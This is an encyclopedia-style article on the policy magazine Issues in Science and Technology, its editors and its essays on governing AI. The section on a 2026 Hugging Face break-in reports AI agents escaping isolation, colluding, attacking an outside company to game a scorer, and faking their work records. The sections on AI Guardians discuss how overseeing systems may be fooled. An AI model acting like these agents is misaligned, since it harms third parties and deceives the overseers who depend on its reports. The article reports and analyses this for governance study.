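# Issues in Science and Technology and its essays on governing artificial intelligence

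## How the magazine works and who has run it since 1984

*Issues in Science and Technology*, usually shortened to *Issues*, is an American quarterly magazine about science and technology policy. The National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University publish it. Its authors include researchers, government officials and business leaders, and they write to persuade. In 2021, for example, Melissa Flagg and Arti Garg argued in *Issues* that the federal government should decentralize its science funding. The magazine's website sorts articles into 22 topics, including artificial intelligence (AI), and the theme of the Fall 2026 issue is AI and public policy.

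In *Issues*, according to the magazine's *About Us* page, people with a stake in public policy share ideas with a broad audience. The editors contrast this with popular magazines, in which journalists report on the work of experts, and professional journals, in which experts write for their colleagues. They say the views of business leaders, state officials and communities count for as much as those of researchers.

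### Founding, editors and publishers

The first issue came out in early September 1984. The New York Times (1984) reported that month that officials at the National Academy of Sciences hoped the magazine would become as pre-eminent in science policy as *Foreign Affairs* is in diplomacy. They gave it a 16-member advisory board headed by Simon Ramo, a former vice chairman of the company TRW. The members included former defense secretary Robert McNamara.

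Frank Press, then president of the Academy, set out the magazine's purpose in *From the Academies*, a one-page statement in that first issue. Press dedicated it to "the broadening of enlightened opinion, reasoned discussion, and informed debate" on matters where science and technology play a critical role. Press thought the magazine was needed because executives and public leaders had to make decisions on such matters and existing publications covered too few of them. *New Voices*, the opening editorial, gave another reason, that scientists and engineers had too often been missing from public debate. In the lead article, the public opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich partly blamed scientists themselves. Yankelovich wanted them to end their isolation, even if this complicated their research, and warned that the public might otherwise turn against them.

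Five people have edited the magazine since then.

| Editor | Years in charge | Publishers in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Hammond | 1984 to the start of 1987 | The three national academies |
| Steven Marcus | 1987 to 1991 | The three national academies |
| Kevin Finneran | 1991 to August 2019 | The academies, with the University of Texas at Dallas from 1992 and Arizona State University from 2013 |
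| Daniel Sarewitz | August 2019 to 2021 | The academies and Arizona State |
| Lisa Margonelli | Since July 2021 | The academies (by 2026, in most places, only the National Academy of Sciences) and Arizona State |

Hammond took on *Issues* as a second job while editing a popular science magazine, and left to start a newsletter, as Mervis reported in *Newsletter To Focus on Its Impact*. Marcus had worked at *Technology Review* and the *New York Times*. Finneran joined the staff under Marcus in mid-1987 and stayed for 32 years. Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State, had held the title of editor since 2013 and called the six years before the handover an apprenticeship. Margonelli, a journalist who has written books about oil and about termites, gave the date of her appointment in *Engaging With Communities*, her editor's column for Fall 2021.

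Three bodies that advise the United States on science launched the magazine. The National Academy of Sciences is the oldest. The National Academy of Engineering and the National Academy of Medicine (until 2015 the Institute of Medicine) followed, and all three now work together as the National Academies, as McNutt and Crow (2020) explained in *Science Institutions for a Complex Fast Paced World*. The magazine's 2011 masthead listed each of them as a sponsor beside the University of Texas at Dallas, and the cover of the Winter 2023 issue, *In the Gray Areas*, still carried their joint name.

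In 2026 the magazine's description of itself named only the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State. So did Exact Editions' *Issues in Science & Technology* page, which sells the digital edition, and the website header above Lloyd's *The Map and the Territory* (2026), a photography feature from October. But the National Academies still listed all three academies as publishers on their website in June 2026. The wording therefore changed in most places between early 2023 and October 2026, and neither publisher appears to have announced it. It may be little more than a change of wording, since the National Academy of Sciences was already the only one of the three academies with its president and a liaison on the 2023 masthead, and its name in the website header links to the site that all three share.

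### Who writes, and on what terms

*Keep on Truckin'*, Finneran's farewell column in the Summer 2019 issue, describes how the magazine found its authors. In the early years the editors favored famous names. Anthony Fauci and C. Everett Koop wrote on AIDS, and the prime ministers of India and Norway, Rajiv Gandhi and Gro Harlem Brundtland, wrote on the global environment. Finneran's successor, Sarewitz, interviewed him that fall in *No End in Sight*, where Finneran called such people the "face cards" and the science policy world of the 1980s "an insider's game." The editors gradually came to think that wisdom was more widely spread, and brought in graduate students, community leaders and citizen activists. The magazine paid none of its authors.

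Finneran wrote that every article "expresses a point of view and argues for that position," and the current rules for authors still follow this principle. On the magazine's *Contact Us* page, the editors ask for a pitch of no more than a page, which must state the main argument, the evidence, the recommendations and the people who should act on them. They prefer a pitch to a finished manuscript because they want to shape the piece before the author drafts it, and they then edit it closely. The rules include nothing about outside peer review.

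According to Finneran, *Issues* was never likely to make money and depends on institutions that are not in the magazine business. In 2019 its website had a hundred times as many visitors as the magazine had subscribers, but online readers brought in no revenue and spent less time with each issue.

In his farewell, Finneran also worried that too few of the nation's leaders were "fully engaging in critical discussions" of AI, human gene editing and climate engineering. By 2019, Barack Obama, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Emmanuel Macron had all spoken publicly about governing AI, according to a dissertation that Miles Brundage completed at Arizona State that year, so it would have been hard to argue that leaders were ignoring the subject. But Finneran was asking for critical discussion, and Brundage largely agreed that it was lacking. He wrote that people concerned with AI governance had not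 reflected much on their methods and had little agreement on what problem they were trying to solve.

### An essay is not a consensus study

Readers can easily mistake an essay in *Issues* for the official view of the National Academies. The Academies are best known for their consensus studies, in which they appoint a committee of experts, often at the government's request, to examine a specific problem and agree on a set of findings. The committee's report then represents the official view of the Academies.

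In 1984, Press called *Issues* "an independent journal of opinion" that would in time air all credible points of view. The first issue ran articles both for and against missile defense, whereas a committee would have had to settle on one set of findings. The magazine's standing disclaimer attributes the views in each article to the author alone. So when an author in *Issues* proposes a new rule for AI, the proposal rests on that author's evidence and reasoning and has no endorsement from the Academies. An advantage of this format is that one author can make a sharp or unpopular proposal that a committee might never agree on.

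### Arizona State and anticipatory governance

Arizona State's role in the magazine began with the Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes (CSPO), a multidisciplinary research group that started at Columbia University in 1998 and moved to Arizona State in 2003. When the university became a co-publisher in 2013, CSPO led its participation and Sarewitz, CSPO's founding director, became editor, as Finneran announced in *A New Era*.

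Sarewitz had long doubted that more science automatically makes life better. In a passage from the 1990s that CSPO's *He Told Us There'd Be Days Like These* reprinted when he retired, he accepted that information technology brings growth and convenience. But he argued that it also weakens community institutions, and that people whose lives change in ways they can't control may turn against science.

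Scholars at Arizona State, including the political scientist David Guston, responded to this kind of worry by developing what they called anticipatory governance. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know little about its effects. Once the effects are plain, companies, users and laws have adapted to the technology, and changing it is hard. Anticipatory governance aims to prepare society to steer a technology while it is still taking shape, since Guston did not think better prediction would solve the problem. This requires foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures, engagement with the public before the main decisions are made, and integration, which means that social scientists and engineers work together during the research.

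Brundage's dissertation carried this outlook into AI. Guston chaired the committee that supervised it. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brundage took a closely related framework, known as responsible research and innovation, and used its four standards to judge how people were governing AI at the time:

- **Anticipation** of possible futures was underdeveloped.
- **Reflexivity**, or the habit of questioning one's own assumptions, was too low among AI researchers.
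- **Inclusion** covered too narrow a range of people.
- **Responsiveness** to the ethical concerns that people had already raised was minimal.

Brundage then tried three ways of doing better. One was a survey of experts about the future of AI. Another was a scenario workshop in June 2017, where participants listed ways the future of AI might vary, arranged them in a two-by-two grid and sketched what each future might look like. This helped them separate questions they had been conflating.

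The third method was formal modeling, which included asking which game from game theory the supposed "AI arms race" resembles. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so an agreement to slow down needs enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so, and the main thing missing is trust. The phrase "arms race" could describe either game, though the two lead to quite different policies.

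There is little evidence that these methods work. Brundage ran or helped to run the exercises and also assessed them, and the case for them rests on a few short case studies and some favorable feedback. The dissertation does show that the approach was used in a real decision. Brundage was directly involved in the publication of GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI released in stages in 2019, and described joint work to list the model's possible good and harmful uses to help decide how to publish it. He also warned that without wider inclusion, the powerful could use such foresight to entrench their position.

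CSPO's institutional ties to *Issues* are well documented. It led the partnership, its founding director edited the magazine, and it lists Margonelli, who has a post at Arizona State's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, among its affiliated scholars. Its intellectual influence on the magazine is inferred from these shared people and interests. Neither Finneran's announcement nor the current rules for authors mention anticipatory governance as a basis for choosing essays. Arizona State probably strengthened an outlook that *Issues* already partly had. Yankelovich wrote in 1984 of a gap between success in science and failure in solving human problems, which is close to what Sarewitz would argue a decade later.

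### The formats in which AI appears

Most of the magazine's writing on AI consists of essays. Older guidelines in the magazine's *Editorial Information* call for features of 4,000 to 5,000 words and shorter pieces, called Perspectives, of 2,000 to 2,500. In 2024 the editors gathered essays on AI into collections.

Experts reply to published essays in the Forum, a letters section that has run since the second issue, as Margonelli noted in *A 40-Year Conversation*. Each letter is about 500 words. The editors print some of the letters and put the full set online. Sarewitz hoped for ardent disagreement, but agreement is common. In the first four letters of the Winter 2023 Forum, on gene therapy, policy analysts and open access to research, the writers all endorsed the essay they were answering and then added something else they wanted to see. The Forum can therefore show how specialists would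 extend an argument, but a lack of criticism there is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

The magazine also publishes long interviews, including ones with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two White House science officials, Alondra Nelson and Arati Prabhakar. The editors talk with scientists, artists and policymakers on the podcast *The Ongoing Transformation*, which Margonelli (2021) announced, then new, in *Deus ex Technologica*.

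*Issues* came to publish fiction through Arizona State University. In 2013 Finneran planned to publish science fiction from a university project that paired writers with scientists and engineers, so that the stories would be based on real technical trends. He also planned links to Future Tense, a collaboration between the university, the think tank New America and the online magazine *Slate*. The website now has a section for Future Tense Fiction.

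### Rules on authors' use of AI

Under its *AI Policy*, *Issues* requires authors to agree not to write copy with generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, and to disclose any use of AI. The ban also covers pitches. In the instructions for authors, the editors ask writers to explain how and why they used AI and with which tools, because they do not want the "superficially polished prose and questionable sourcing of an LLM," or large language model.

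The policy's more principled reason is that conversations about building support for policy change "can only be had among humans." Most authors are specialists, not professional writers, and the editors see it as their job to help them develop an argument and explain it to outsiders. In many other settings, people now give this work to a chatbot. The policy describes no method for detecting a breach, so it relies on authors to be honest.

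The staff have more freedom to use AI, though the editors keep it out of the writing. For transcription and search, the staff use AI tools they have vetted, and they promise to disclose any other substantive use. They also use AI for "answer engine optimization," which means trying to make articles easier for AI search tools and chatbots to find and cite.

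## Jobs, autonomous weapons and human control: the essays before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several authors in *Issues* had asked how much work and how many decisions people should hand over to machines. *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, a Spring 2014 essay by Stuart Elliott of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, tried to estimate how many American jobs computers and robots might be able to do. Workers who lost their jobs to machines had mostly found others, as economists had long held they would, but Elliott doubted that this would continue because the new technology could affect so many occupations at once, including medicine and law.

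Elliott sampled articles published in two technical journals from 2003 to 2012 and noted what research systems could do in language, reasoning, vision and movement. He compared these abilities with O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates the abilities each occupation needs on a seven-point scale. The systems performed at about level 4, and roughly 81% of jobs needed nothing higher. If machines took over all of those jobs, workers would have to move into fields such as health care, science and law. The country had managed a shift of that size once before, when workers left farming, but it took a century and a half. Many people would also struggle with the harder jobs, and he thought machines might learn to do those too.

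The 81% is a rough estimate of what could become technically possible, not a prediction of layoffs. Elliott admitted that his method could miss skills such as the common sense a receptionist needs when a caller makes an odd request. He also expected employers to take decades to adopt the technology. The press release for the essay, *Tech advances could eliminate the majority of current jobs* (2014), was bolder and said machines would have these abilities within ten to twenty years. Elliott called the study exploratory and wanted researchers to repeat it in more detail once or twice a decade.

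### The Etzionis on what to regulate

Three years later the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, considered jobs alongside two other fears about AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Summer 2017), they opposed general controls on AI research but supported a pause on some weapons and a national review of AI's effect on employment.

They opposed general controls on AI partly because nobody could say what such controls would cover. They agreed with a Stanford study panel that AI "isn't any one thing" and that its risks differ from field to field. They knew that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk, among others, took existential risk seriously, meaning the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future. But they thought people were wrong to assume that a smarter machine would also have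 a will of its own, and they found it hard to see why driverless cars, for example, would unite to march on Washington. A released prisoner may do wrong because he can now follow desires he already had, but machines, they wrote, "have no goals or motivations of their own," and greater intelligence would not give them any.

The Etzionis also did not want to risk AI's benefits by restricting research over a danger they considered speculative. AI was already helping doctors detect cancer and pilots avoid collisions. In one trial, a surgical robot sewed up intestines better than human surgeons did, although surgeons had to help it 40% of the time. The Etzionis also doubted that any limit would hold when so many countries were doing the research.

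On the narrower problem of weapons, the Etzionis supported a pause until nations could agree on limits. Treaties already covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and landmines, which are fairly easy to identify. Autonomous weapons are harder to identify because many ordinary weapons contain some software that acts by itself. To find a workable line, the Etzionis described three levels of autonomy. With a human "in the loop," a person must choose the target and order the use of force, and they gave Israel's Iron Dome missile defense as an example. With a human "on the loop," the weapon can select a target and fire, but a person can override it, as with a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human input. They wanted to explore whether all nations, including Russia, China and North Korea, would agree to ban at least the fully autonomous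 ones.

### AI Guardians and the Cyber Age Commission

For smart technology in general, the Etzionis proposed AI Guardians, AI systems that would keep other AI systems within set limits. They wanted oversight like that of auditors over businesses and principals over teachers. A Guardian would stop a weapon from firing on a school or a mosque, or from relying on a single source of intelligence. In a driverless car, it would enforce the speed limit even if the car had learned from other drivers to ignore it. Slides for a fall 2016 course at the University of Washington mentioned "Etzioni's Guardian systems" before the essay appeared.

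They did not think human supervisors could do this job, because AI programs were becoming too complicated for people to follow and only another machine could react fast enough to call off a strike when a child ran into the target area. They expected unreliable Guardians to lose customers, as bad auditors do, and suggested a third layer of AI to check the Guardians. They conceded that no such system would be perfect and left people with the final authority to shut everything down. This reliance on people is the weakest part of the proposal. If people can't follow what an AI system is doing, they will have the same trouble with its Guardian, and the power to shut a system down is useful only if somebody notices in time that it has gone wrong.

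The Etzionis noted that 1.1 million secretarial jobs had disappeared between 2000 and 2010. They also cited an estimate that software for searching legal documents would eventually let one lawyer do the work of 500, though this came from the founder of a company that sold such software. Economists disagreed about whether enough new jobs would appear. The Etzionis therefore wanted a respected nonpartisan body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, to review all the evidence on whether the country faced a growing shortage of jobs. Elliott, by contrast, had asked for regular studies of what the technology could do.

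If the verdict was bad, the president would appoint a Cyber Age Commission, modeled on the 9/11 Commission, to consider retraining, public works, a basic income and shorter working hours. They thought its most important task would be to hold public hearings and start a national conversation about a society in which robots did most of the work. In the Summer 2018 Forum, Mary L. Gray of Microsoft Research objected to making young people responsible for acquiring the "right skills." She agreed with the essay she was answering that a country should treat its people's skills as a national resource.

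### The reply in the Forum and the case for acting early

Most letters in the Forum are friendly, but *Eyes on AI* (Fall 2017) is not. The online version lists its author's positions at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics center but omits the name. The positions match those in a biography of the ethicist Wendell Wallach published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, so he very probably wrote it.

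The author agreed that fear of existential risk did not justify regulating all AI development, but thought the Etzionis had made it seem that AI would need very little regulation. Somebody still had to decide which systems were safe to deploy, and many of the systems in use could be biased and could not explain their results.

The criticism was sharpest on weapons. The Etzionis had not mentioned international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Iron Dome and the Korean sentries are defensive systems, which the proposed bans did not focus on. According to the letter's author, the main dispute was over how much human control is enough when a machine kills, even if a person is in or on the loop. This is a good point, since a person with two seconds to override a weapon is technically on the loop but has very little control. The author was less fair in saying the Etzionis had suggested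 that a ban would hinder robots that clear mines or rescue the wounded. They had only asked scholars to also consider whether it is ethical to send a person into danger when a robot could go instead.

The author accepted their forecast for jobs but called unemployment a political and economic challenge, not an issue of AI governance. For problems such as bias, privacy and security, the letter recommended standards, testing and oversight. Industry would do much of this work, because existing government approaches were "sadly inadequate for the task," but the author also wanted a way to enforce the standards.

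In July 2017 Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark's *Op-ed: Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* made the case for acting early. All three were members of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. They were responding to a speech in which Musk had urged American governors to create a regulator for AI, not to the Etzionis' essay, which has almost the same title. Governments usually regulate a technology after something has gone wrong, but the three thought it unwise to wait with AI, because it was developing too fast and too much was at stake. This is close to the reasoning behind anticipatory governance at Arizona State. As a first step, though, they wanted officials only to learn what was happening in AI, with rules to come later. The Etzionis might not have objected, since they too saw reasons to watch for signs of AI "running amok."

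Oren Etzioni later moved some way toward his critics. In *Point: Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he still opposed regulating research but proposed five rules for applications:

- Nobody should weaponize AI.
- The people who own, operate or build an AI system are responsible under existing law for what it does.
- An AI system must disclose that it is not human.
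- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without permission.
- It must not increase existing bias.

He wanted existing agencies to enforce these rules because he thought a single new AI regulator would be unworkable. He also described a danger that the 2017 essay had not discussed, which is that a machine can do harm without having any goals of its own. An AI system told to free up disk space might delete somebody's only copy of a PhD thesis, because it pursues the goal it was given "whether or not you like the implications."

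### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

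OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt found that many agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. These agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A handful thought about alerting a human, but none tried.

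The Etzionis' premise holds only in the narrow sense that the agents were mostly pursuing a goal people had given them, which was to pass a test. But the Etzionis' argument also depended on smart machines not pursuing things their makers don't want, and hundreds of these agents pursued such things. They also united without anyone telling them to, which the Etzionis had found hard to imagine of driverless cars. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, though several of these believed they had little chance left.

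The evidence about motives is imperfect because Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify the agents' reasons and had little time to check the results, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior. The incident does not show that AI will destroy humanity, but people can no longer dismiss that risk on the ground that machines lack motives. The Etzionis' other argument, about the downsides of restricting research, is unaffected.

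It is also a problem for AI Guardians. The agents believed that an AI scorer would check the records of their work for cheating, and they put great effort into faking those records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, mostly small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so nobody knows whether the deception would have worked. Still, anyone who builds a Guardian now has to assume that the system it supervises may try to fool it, a possibility the Etzionis did not discuss.

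### Shneiderman's human-centered AI

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted people to stay in charge without relying on a second layer of machines. His essay *Human-Centered AI* (Winter 2021) begins with his public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that would act on their own initiative, based on a user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. He uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI that strengthens people's abilities in this way.

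Shneiderman traced the disagreement to two ways of gaining knowledge. Rationalists, in his account, follow Aristotle and trust logic, fixed categories and formal methods. Empiricists follow Leonardo da Vinci, who watched birds and flowing water, and keep revising their beliefs as they observe. Shneiderman thought rationalists dominated AI and too readily assumed that enough data could replace expert knowledge. One of his examples was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from web searches. It worked for a while, but people began to search in new ways, Google changed its search software, and the predictions failed so badly that the company shut the project down.

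Shneiderman's labels fit only loosely. Aristotle was a keen observer of animals, and machine learning, which Shneiderman puts on the rationalist side, gets its patterns from data. But Shneiderman's practical advice, that designers should watch people use their systems and learn from the trouble they have, does not depend on this history.

Shneiderman treated automation and human control as separate, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. A digital camera, for instance, contains plenty of AI, but users still get the pictures they want. He blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, on designers who had put autonomy first. Angelique Taylor explained in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), a review of Shneiderman's later book, that software receiving data from a faulty sensor kept pushing the planes' noses down, and that the pilots did not know how to override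 it.

The essay's main design example is about an older person at home. Conventional AI might lead to a robot that clears the dinner table and loads the dishwasher. Shneiderman would instead build a small dishwasher into the table or beside it, so that the person could slide the plates in and have them clean for the next meal. He thought this would help people feel capable, unlike waiting for a robot. His design needs no AI. *AI Future* (2021), a notice of the essay from ACM SIGAI, a society of AI researchers, similarly remarked that such forethought might lead designers not to develop a product. The dishwasher would not help someone who can't lift a plate. For people who need more help, Shneiderman looked to volunteers who deliver meals, with algorithms to plan their routes and match them with people they would get along with.

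Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, liked much of this but disagreed that computers should always be tools and never teammates. Some work needs a robot's body, such as surgery in places a surgeon can hardly reach by traditional methods. She pointed out that fast, repetitive factory work may call for high automation and little human control. She also warned that human-centered design takes time and staff that many organizations lack.

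Shneiderman recommended that engineers test their software thoroughly and build in the equivalent of an airplane's flight recorder. He said managers should budget for safety and report failures and near misses, while government agencies, insurers and other outside groups should certify systems and investigate accidents. He found a National Algorithms Safety Board appealing but thought it more realistic to strengthen existing agencies.

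The Hugging Face incident supports his case for recorders, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on the agents' records to reconstruct what had happened. But the agents had tampered with some of those records, and the investigators had so many to read that they had to leave much of the reading to AI. His forecast that AI would develop into better tools rather than "teammates, partners, and collaborators" has held up less well. That same July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, many of them for days.

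### From principles to purchasing rules

Both replies in the Spring 2021 Forum, published as *Maintaining Control Over AI*, supported Shneiderman. One writer compared his ideas with the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, which share the core goal of "human-centric" AI and had been endorsed by more than 50 countries. The writer worried that few people were measuring whether governments kept to these principles. When Congress first allowed electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual reports, which were still useful fifty years later. The writer wanted something similar for AI, with a formal assessment before an organization deploys a system and public reporting afterward.

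Three academics, one of them at Arizona State, wrote the other reply. They wanted designers to put "human values first" and to consider the wider community as well as a system's users. They drew up 26 pledges for designers, stakeholders and regulators. Many, such as a promise to build "with empathy, humility, integrity, honor, and probity," would be hard to check. Shneiderman had made the same complaint about principles like "mitigate social biases," which do not specify when an engineer's job is done.

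In February 2021, Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian proposed in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* that the federal government require vendors to follow AI principles as a condition of selling to it. They did not mention Shneiderman, but CSPO, the Arizona State research group, presented their essay with his in *Not That Smart* and described federal purchasing as a way to spread human-centered AI.

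A federal agency buys things by publishing a request for proposals and signing a contract with the winning bidder. Until December 2018, the contract generally had to go to the lowest qualifying bidder, even for information technology. Doty and Sarkesian wanted the government to add standards for AI, either in each request or in the purchasing rules. Sellers might have to allow audits, disclose their training data and describe the effects on privacy. Customs and Border Protection could not explain the failure rates of a biometric system it had bought, because the seller considered the technology proprietary. Under such standards, the agency could have demanded details of the technology before it signed the contract.

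Doty and Sarkesian hoped that large sellers such as Microsoft and Amazon would then improve their products for other customers too. The government spent more than $20.7 billion on information technology, software and related engineering in fiscal year 2019, but only part of that went on AI, so the figure exaggerates the government's power in the AI market. Purchasing rules would also not cover the 53% of federal AI that agencies had built themselves. Agencies would need experts to check sellers' claims, and Doty and Sarkesian acknowledged that the government struggles to match private salaries. *Issues* returned to the idea in Spring 2024 with *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, which warned that the government was still adopting AI "without robust and consistent safeguards."

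## Generative AI, historical precedents and public oversight: the 2024 collections

In 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, *Issues* published two collections of essays about governing AI. *An AI Society*, in the Winter issue, has 11 short essays by social scientists and humanities scholars. The essays came out of a working group on AI and justice that Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, convened at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. *Strategies to Govern AI Effectively* has five longer essays, condensed from papers written for a panel of experts. The National Academy of Sciences convened the panel with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands. Essays in both collections call for people outside the AI industry to have more say over the technology.

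### Works without an author

In *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, Crawford and the law professor Jason Schultz argued that AI had upset copyright law for both the works used to train it and the works it produces. A typical lawsuit compares one work with one unauthorized copy, but the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion contained 5 billion images and captions. Crawford and Schultz expected American courts to allow training on protected works as fair use, an exemption that sometimes lets people use such works without permission. In 2015, a court allowed Google to scan books for a searchable index on this ground.

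The output of AI systems raises separate copyright questions. Copyright gives authors a temporary monopoly as an incentive to create, and an algorithm needs no such incentive, so the US Copyright Office does not accept AI as an author. Crawford and Schultz thought that people who write prompts would rarely qualify either, because the model has more control over the result than they do. They concluded that billions of AI-generated works belonged to nobody. If a model produces an infringing picture of Mickey Mouse, a court has to decide who did the copying: the people who gathered the data, the company that trained the model or the user.

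The conclusion about ownership was too broad. In 2023 the Copyright Office had protected the text and arrangement of a comic book but not its AI-generated images, so people can own their part of a mixed work. Judges have since disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In February 2025 one ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. In June another held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not.

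Crawford and Schultz wanted more than stronger copyright, which they thought mostly served media companies. They saw an early model for protecting creative workers in the recent union agreements of Hollywood writers, actors and directors, many of whom own no copyright in their films.

### Military targeting and public attention

In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned the idea that AI makes war more precise. She noted that Ukrainian drones could identify and target 64 types of Russian military objects without a human operator, and that Israel's military used AI to recommend targets at a reportedly unprecedented rate. Such systems depend on large, current sets of labeled examples. Even an accurate weapon can kill the wrong person if the target is misidentified, and neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish enough detail for outsiders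 to check whether the systems pick the right targets.

Suchman's main evidence of error came from policing, where the news organization The Markup found that fewer than 1% of the predictions from one type of software matched reported crimes. That finding is a fair warning about software that guesses who poses a threat, but it is less relevant to software that recognizes a tank in a photograph. Suchman questioned whether the data behind a weapon deserved any trust, while the Etzionis' 2017 essay had focused on how much autonomy the weapon should have. She wanted governments to move money from AI warfare to negotiation and eventual demilitarization. The secrecy she described supports outside testing more than it supports disarmament, which would need a separate argument.

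In *Protect Information Systems to Preserve Attention*, the media scholar Mark Andrejevic was concerned with what AI might do to citizens' attention. OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman had imagined viewers asking AI for a new ending to a TV show, with themselves as a main character. Andrejevic replied that endless personal entertainment might please consumers but would leave them little time for public affairs. Some technologists had suggested delegating this attention to software. The physicist César Hidalgo, for example, proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would infer their political preferences and act on them.

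Governments once justified regulating broadcasters on the grounds that few channels were available. Andrejevic argued that attention is now the scarce resource and that regulators should protect the shared information environment, not just check individual products. He did not say which rules would do this. Because attention is always limited, his argument could justify controls on almost anything people watch or read. A workable version would need a much narrower target.

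Other essays in the collection discussed what AI leaves out. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Rettberg (2024) feared that models trained largely on American material would crowd out stories such as *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a Norwegian children's classic in which the townspeople reform three thieves. Florian Jaton described how the datasets that engineers treat as "ground truth" reflect the choices of the teams that build them. Stephanie Dick, Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and Matt Canute warned that people were narrowing the meaning of intelligence to match what AI could do.

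Xiaochang Li traced today's methods to IBM's speech researchers, who in the 1970s gave up on modeling linguistic knowledge and used statistics to predict the next words. Their training data included over 100,000 pages of testimony that IBM had typed onto punched cards for a federal antitrust case against the company. Li argued that models built only to predict text do so regardless of whether it is true. This describes the first stage of training, but companies now also train models on human ratings and on whether their answers are correct, though models still make things up.

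### Ananny and the argument over extreme risk

In *Make AI a Public Problem*, the communication scholar Mike Ananny thought generative AI had become a public problem, in the philosopher John Dewey's sense, because people now use it to explain the world to each other. For Dewey, a problem is public when it has indirect consequences that people must manage together, whatever their own wealth or interests, as polluted water does. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about climate change gets a statistically acceptable account of something the public has to decide about. When chatbots invent facts, they mislead some people and give everyone more reason to distrust what they read.

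Ananny also urged everyone to reject technology companies and AI "godfathers" who say that generative AI is both an existential threat and a problem only technologists can manage. A person can accept either claim without the other, because whether people could lose control of AI depends on how the systems behave, while who should decide what to do about it is a political question. Ananny gave good reasons for not leaving the decision to technologists, but none for thinking the danger unreal. A company's claim that its product is dangerously powerful is worth checking because the company may well benefit from it, but the claim could still be true.

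Many researchers who take extreme risk seriously agree with Ananny about who should decide. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Later that year Yoshua Bengio, one of the "godfathers," and other scientists argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that companies were building increasingly independent systems without knowing how to make them reliably pursue the intended goals, and that governments should step in. If they are right about the danger, it is a public problem in Dewey's sense, because it threatens people who have never used AI. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a real, though far smaller, example of AI agents pursuing things their makers did not want.

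This reply is stronger than Ananny's dismissal of existential risk, but finding out whether a model is dangerous takes expertise and access that AI companies mostly control. The public can decide well only if independent experts can test the models too.

In *The Question Isn't Asset or Threat; It's Oversight*, Emmanuel Didier compared Bengio's view with that of Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Bengio thought ChatGPT was revolutionary, so he called for great caution. LeCun thought it combined older methods, and that the real risk of fake news lay in its spread, which AI tools could help limit much as spam filters limit spam. Didier concluded that both views lead to oversight of AI companies. But the kinds of oversight would be very different, since tools that limit the spread of fake news do nothing about a system that its makers can't control.

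### The Sunnylands panel and its editorial

The experts behind the second collection met online in November 2023 and in person at Sunnylands the following February. Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025), in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, the book that later printed the full papers, counted three Nobel laureates among them. In May 2024 the panel's work led to an editorial in PNAS, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences. Blau, Cerf and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, worried that AI would make it harder to verify research, credit the right people and repeat studies. They set out five principles:

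- Scientists should disclose how they used AI and credit human and AI contributions separately.
- They remain responsible for the accuracy of anything AI produces for them.
- They should label AI-generated data so that nobody mistakes it for real observations.
- They should use AI ethically and fairly. Peer review, promotion and funding decisions need careful human oversight.
- They should keep monitoring AI's effects on science and involve the public.

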